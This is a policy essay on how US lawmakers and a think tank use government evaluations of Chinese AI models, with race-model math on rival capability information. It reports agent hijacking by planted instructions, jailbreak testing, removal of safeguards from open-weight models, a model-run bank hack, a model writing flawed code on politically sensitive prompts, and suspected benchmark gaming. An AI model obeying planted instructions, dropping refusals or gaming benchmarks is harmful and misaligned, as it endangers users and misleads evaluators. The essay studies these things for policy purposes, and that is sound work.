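The first two results support the report's boldest claim, that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. But the chairmen's own example shows a lag of five months, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and the American developer reported on Zhipu's model in September. UK AISI had already estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in hacking. The chairmen have a better argument that relying on such a lag is unsafe, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and anyone could download something similar five months later.

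Anthropic helped make its Mythos model a standard for measuring the threat from Chinese AI. In May it gave committee members one of the first live demonstrations of the model in Congress, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In July, members of both committees took part in a war game about what would happen if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI.

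The result on stripped safeguards fits the chairmen's recommendations less well. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model from any country to stop refusing harmful requests, so the American open-weight model they want would have the same weakness. They could reply that an American developer might withhold the weights of its most dangerous models, and that American businesses would at least stop depending on Chinese suppliers. But the $4,400 figure is evidence about open weights in general, though the chairmen apply it only to China.

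### "Red Lines" and the 72-hour assessment

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies more heavily on CAISI. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the report, though CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control.

Remler makes good use of the finding that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey planted instructions. He points out that this weakness remains when companies run the models on their own machines. He recommends federal security alerts about Chinese models, and testing guidelines for the American cloud companies that host them.

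Remler's use of the party-narrative scores is weaker. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 repeated 9.3% of the party's talking points, and the R1-0528 update four months later repeated 25.7%. From this rise he concludes that Chinese models become more ideological "with each newer, better model", but DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, scored only about 12% in the same evaluation. He also writes that CAISI found in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less than R1, but CAISI had compared it with V3.1. In May, a month before *Red Lines* came out, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than its American counterpart on most benchmarks.

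Remler's main proposal is that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Commerce would announce in advance which developers it planned to cover, and every assessment would include at least the hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship tests that CAISI ran in 2025. Other agencies would get any classified findings within 96 hours. He wants Congress to provide $10–20 million a year for this work, which would at least double CAISI's regular budget.

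Remler complains that all three assessments published by June had come out weeks or months late, but CAISI published its V4 results a week after the model's release. CAISI also took a week to publish on Kimi K3, and in that time it and UK AISI tested only the model's hacking ability. Doing more tests in less than half the time would be hard. Speed is useful, though, because news coverage peaks early. One day after Kimi K3 came out, Axios declared that America's lead had been erased. A fixed list of tests and developers would also make it harder for officials to publish only the results they liked.

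*Red Lines* is most original in its argument against rankings. Remler thinks that comparing China with the United States leads to complacency when the gap grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He would rather ask what a Chinese model can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack without human help is dangerous even if an American one is better at it.

Remler illustrates the point with two charts of results from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The first, "A Widening Cyber Gap", shows the best score from each country, with America pulling ahead. The second compares the same kind of scores with rough thresholds of danger and shows the Chinese models getting closer to them. The scores come from several testers who used different tools, so part of the gap could reflect the tools.

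Events have given his argument some support. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House chairmen. The attacker succeeded even though DeepSeek's models were well behind the American frontier in hacking.

### Behind or catching up, the advice is to speed up

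Within a few months, the House Select Committee on China treated both China's lag in AI and doubts about that lag as reasons to press harder. In an April 2026 report on chips, the committee wrote that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment led to "lagging model capabilities", and complained that the United States had not fully exploited this dependence. By November, the committee's chairman was warning that the lag could no longer be assumed.

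Others have made the same pair of arguments. Mahmood testified to the committee in April that China was about seven months behind and that its successes should increasingly be seen as the product of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. In July Garbarino told CNBC that China was "no longer just nipping at our heels" but "racing to close the gap", as quoted on Slashdot. *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, suggests that even if American models keep scoring higher on benchmarks, China could gain an advantage by using cheap open models in factories and learning from the data.

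A test result is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change the decision. If an adviser would recommend the same policy whether Chinese models lagged by two months, eight months or two years, citing the lag makes the advice sound more authoritative but does not inform it. Export controls could still be sensible at all of those lags, because they might preserve a large lead or rebuild a small one. But someone who holds that view does not need CAISI's estimate, and should be able to say what evidence would count against the policy.

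Calls to move faster can mean different things. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter issue by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, treats the shrinking gap in hacking ability as a reason for defenders to hurry before models without safeguards catch up with today's best. That does not require anyone to build more powerful models sooner. Remler's August 2026 article in Just Security, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, goes further. It cites CAISI's five reports and argues that the most durable response is to "go on offense against China's AI developers", though it opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

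People who argue for restraint seldom use the scores, although they could. If China is eight months behind, an American developer could delay a risky model for three months of extra testing and still be ahead. That conclusion appears in none of these congressional documents. Remler's closest proposal, in Just Security, is for common tests that any model could pass or fail, "American or foreign". In *Red Lines*, though, he calls those who favour working with Beijing on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety.

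In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these reported terms depends on which country's models are ahead, or by how much.

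Moolenaar and Garbarino published their report hours after Trump came home. The Reuters story *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, carried by the Jerusalem Post, contrasts the president's warm tone in Shenzhen with the chairmen's warning. The chairmen asked him to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies use those developers' products.

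### Chinese uses of the scores

Chinese state media promoted Kimi K3 much as an American developer promotes a new model. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) appeared three days before the British and American institutes published their hacking results. It reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked the model third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The article also said that Moonshot was seeking shareholders' approval for a Hong Kong listing, that its annual recurring revenue had risen from $200 million to $300 million between April and June, and that it charged more than three times as much for output as Z.ai did for GLM-5.2. An expert quoted in the story expected global investors to reassess Chinese AI companies.

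Moonshot was more modest, and Clark quotes the company as writing that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". This conceded in advance the main point of a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Clark suspected that the model's high scores overstated its ability, because Moonshot might have tuned it to do well on benchmarks.

Neither the Chinese government nor the developers appear to have published a detailed reply to CAISI's findings. The Chinese business site Huxiu did respond to *Red Lines*, publishing an edited translation in September, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Its headline describes the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts. An editor's note calls the report a product of confrontational thinking, meant to persuade the US government to suppress China, and warns that it does not represent objective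 facts.

The translation also makes China look stronger than the original does, so an American warning about Chinese AI reached Chinese readers partly as proof of its success. Remler wrote that Chinese models were "increasingly useful" for tasks relevant to biological weapons, but the translation says their abilities in this area may rival America's. After a comparison of software scores, it adds that the gap is gradually narrowing. It also omits Remler's section on censorship and propaganda, where he discusses CAISI's party-narrative scores.

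### What formal models say about knowing a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first published in 2013, examines whether racing teams are safer if they know how capable their rivals are. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

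Suppose that there are two teams, that both know the capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, a developer with a lead of Δ has to limit its safety to Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70% for a lead of 0.3 and 40% for a lead of 0.6.

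Now suppose that neither team knows any capability, including its own, and that each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both choose the same safety, each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount x then costs a team x/2, because it wins half the time with a less safe AI. But the cut also raises its chance of winning by x, and winning is worth e × s more than losing. The two effects balance when

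s = 1/(2e).

With e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. When capabilities are public, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages about 67%. This extra information makes the race more dangerous on average, because the leader is under heavy pressure when the race is close.

With these numbers, publishing the capabilities raises the risk on average but lowers it whenever the lead turns out to be more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined this more generally in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a model in which a lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that the earlier result does not always hold, because racers have less reason to cut corners if they learn that they are far apart and more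 reason if they learn that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them.

On this reasoning, CAISI's eight-month estimate in May should have calmed the race, and its four-month estimate for hacking in July should have intensified it. But published evaluations fit these race models only partly. In both race models, the racers are the ones who learn something, but American developers can test an open-weight Chinese model themselves as soon as they can download it. Legislators, journalists and customers learn more from CAISI's reports, and they appear in neither race model. The reports also cover released AI models, while a race to build a decisive AI would depend on unreleased ones. And developers of cheap AI models that help DoorDash or Airbnb are competing for sales, not for a single prize.

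The race models are more useful for assessing policies that slow a rival. In the two-team case, a larger lead lets the leader be safer, which is a good theoretical argument for export controls. But controls may also increase hostility, which can make the race more dangerous even if the leader stays ahead. If controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

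### Why governments and buyers still need the results

These models do not justify keeping evaluations of Chinese models secret. Chinese developers publish little about safety themselves. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and could match only 31 (3.6%) to a published safety result. Only nine of the releases had results available by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately, and counting every release gives minor versions the same weight as flagships, but customers still have little published evidence for judging a model's safety.

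Customers are also heavily exposed to Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, and Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Neither company would learn much from a national ranking, but both would benefit from knowing how easily planted instructions can hijack a model, or whether its code has hidden weaknesses. Remler cites a study by the security company CrowdStrike, which found DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write severely flawed code when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If the usual rate were 20%, it could rise to 30%, and a company testing the model only on ordinary prompts would not detect the increase.

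An evaluation that finds a large gap can also correct a false alarm. When the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at building exploits, they gave officials a reason to doubt that America's lead had vanished a week earlier. In models of an AI race, a government that believes the race is closer than it is cuts safety needlessly. But the result can correct that belief only if people remember that it covers only hacking and will soon be out of date. The chairmen made their claim about Zhipu's model roughly four months after the Kimi K3 result.

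### Whether the evaluations have changed anything

In several cases, policy positions came before the evaluations, so the evaluations cannot have caused them. On April 16, 2025, five months before CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China called the company a "profound threat" to national security, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee also asked for stronger export controls to slow Chinese AI companies, CyberScoop reported. When CAISI's evaluation came out, Axios quoted a reaction that began by saying it "confirms what people have long warned", which suggests that some readers took it as support for what they already believed.

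Government measures followed the evaluations, but the timing doesn't show that the evaluations caused them, because many other things happened in the same months, including the accusations that Chinese developers had copied American models and the launch of Mythos. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require annual reports to Congress on China's AI capabilities. The clearest documented effect of the evaluations is on the arguments themselves, since the chairmen and Remler cite test results by name and base recommendations on them.

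The evaluations have had no obvious effect on demand. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site in the year before the House report, and the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese. Demand might have grown even faster without CAISI's warnings. One way to find out would be to compare models that CAISI tested with similar ones that it did not:

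effect = (change in use of tested models) − (change in use of untested models).

If American companies' use of the Chinese models CAISI tested rose by 30% after it published its evaluations, and their use of untested Chinese models rose by 50%, the estimated effect of publication would be a reduction in growth of 20 percentage points. But CAISI tends to choose the strongest and most famous models, whose use would probably have grown at a different rate anyway. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a study showing that the evaluations made American developers spend more or test less.

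Remler describes a benchmark of harmful biology questions on which Tencent's models refused 98% of requests at first but only 6% in later releases, while ByteDance's refusal rate fell from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler takes this as a sign that Chinese developers add safeguards to match published scores instead of building them in from the start. That may be so, though the developers might have fixed the problem in their next models without any publicity. If publication did prompt the repair, competition over scores made those models safer, the opposite of what *Racing to the Precipice* would lead one to expect.
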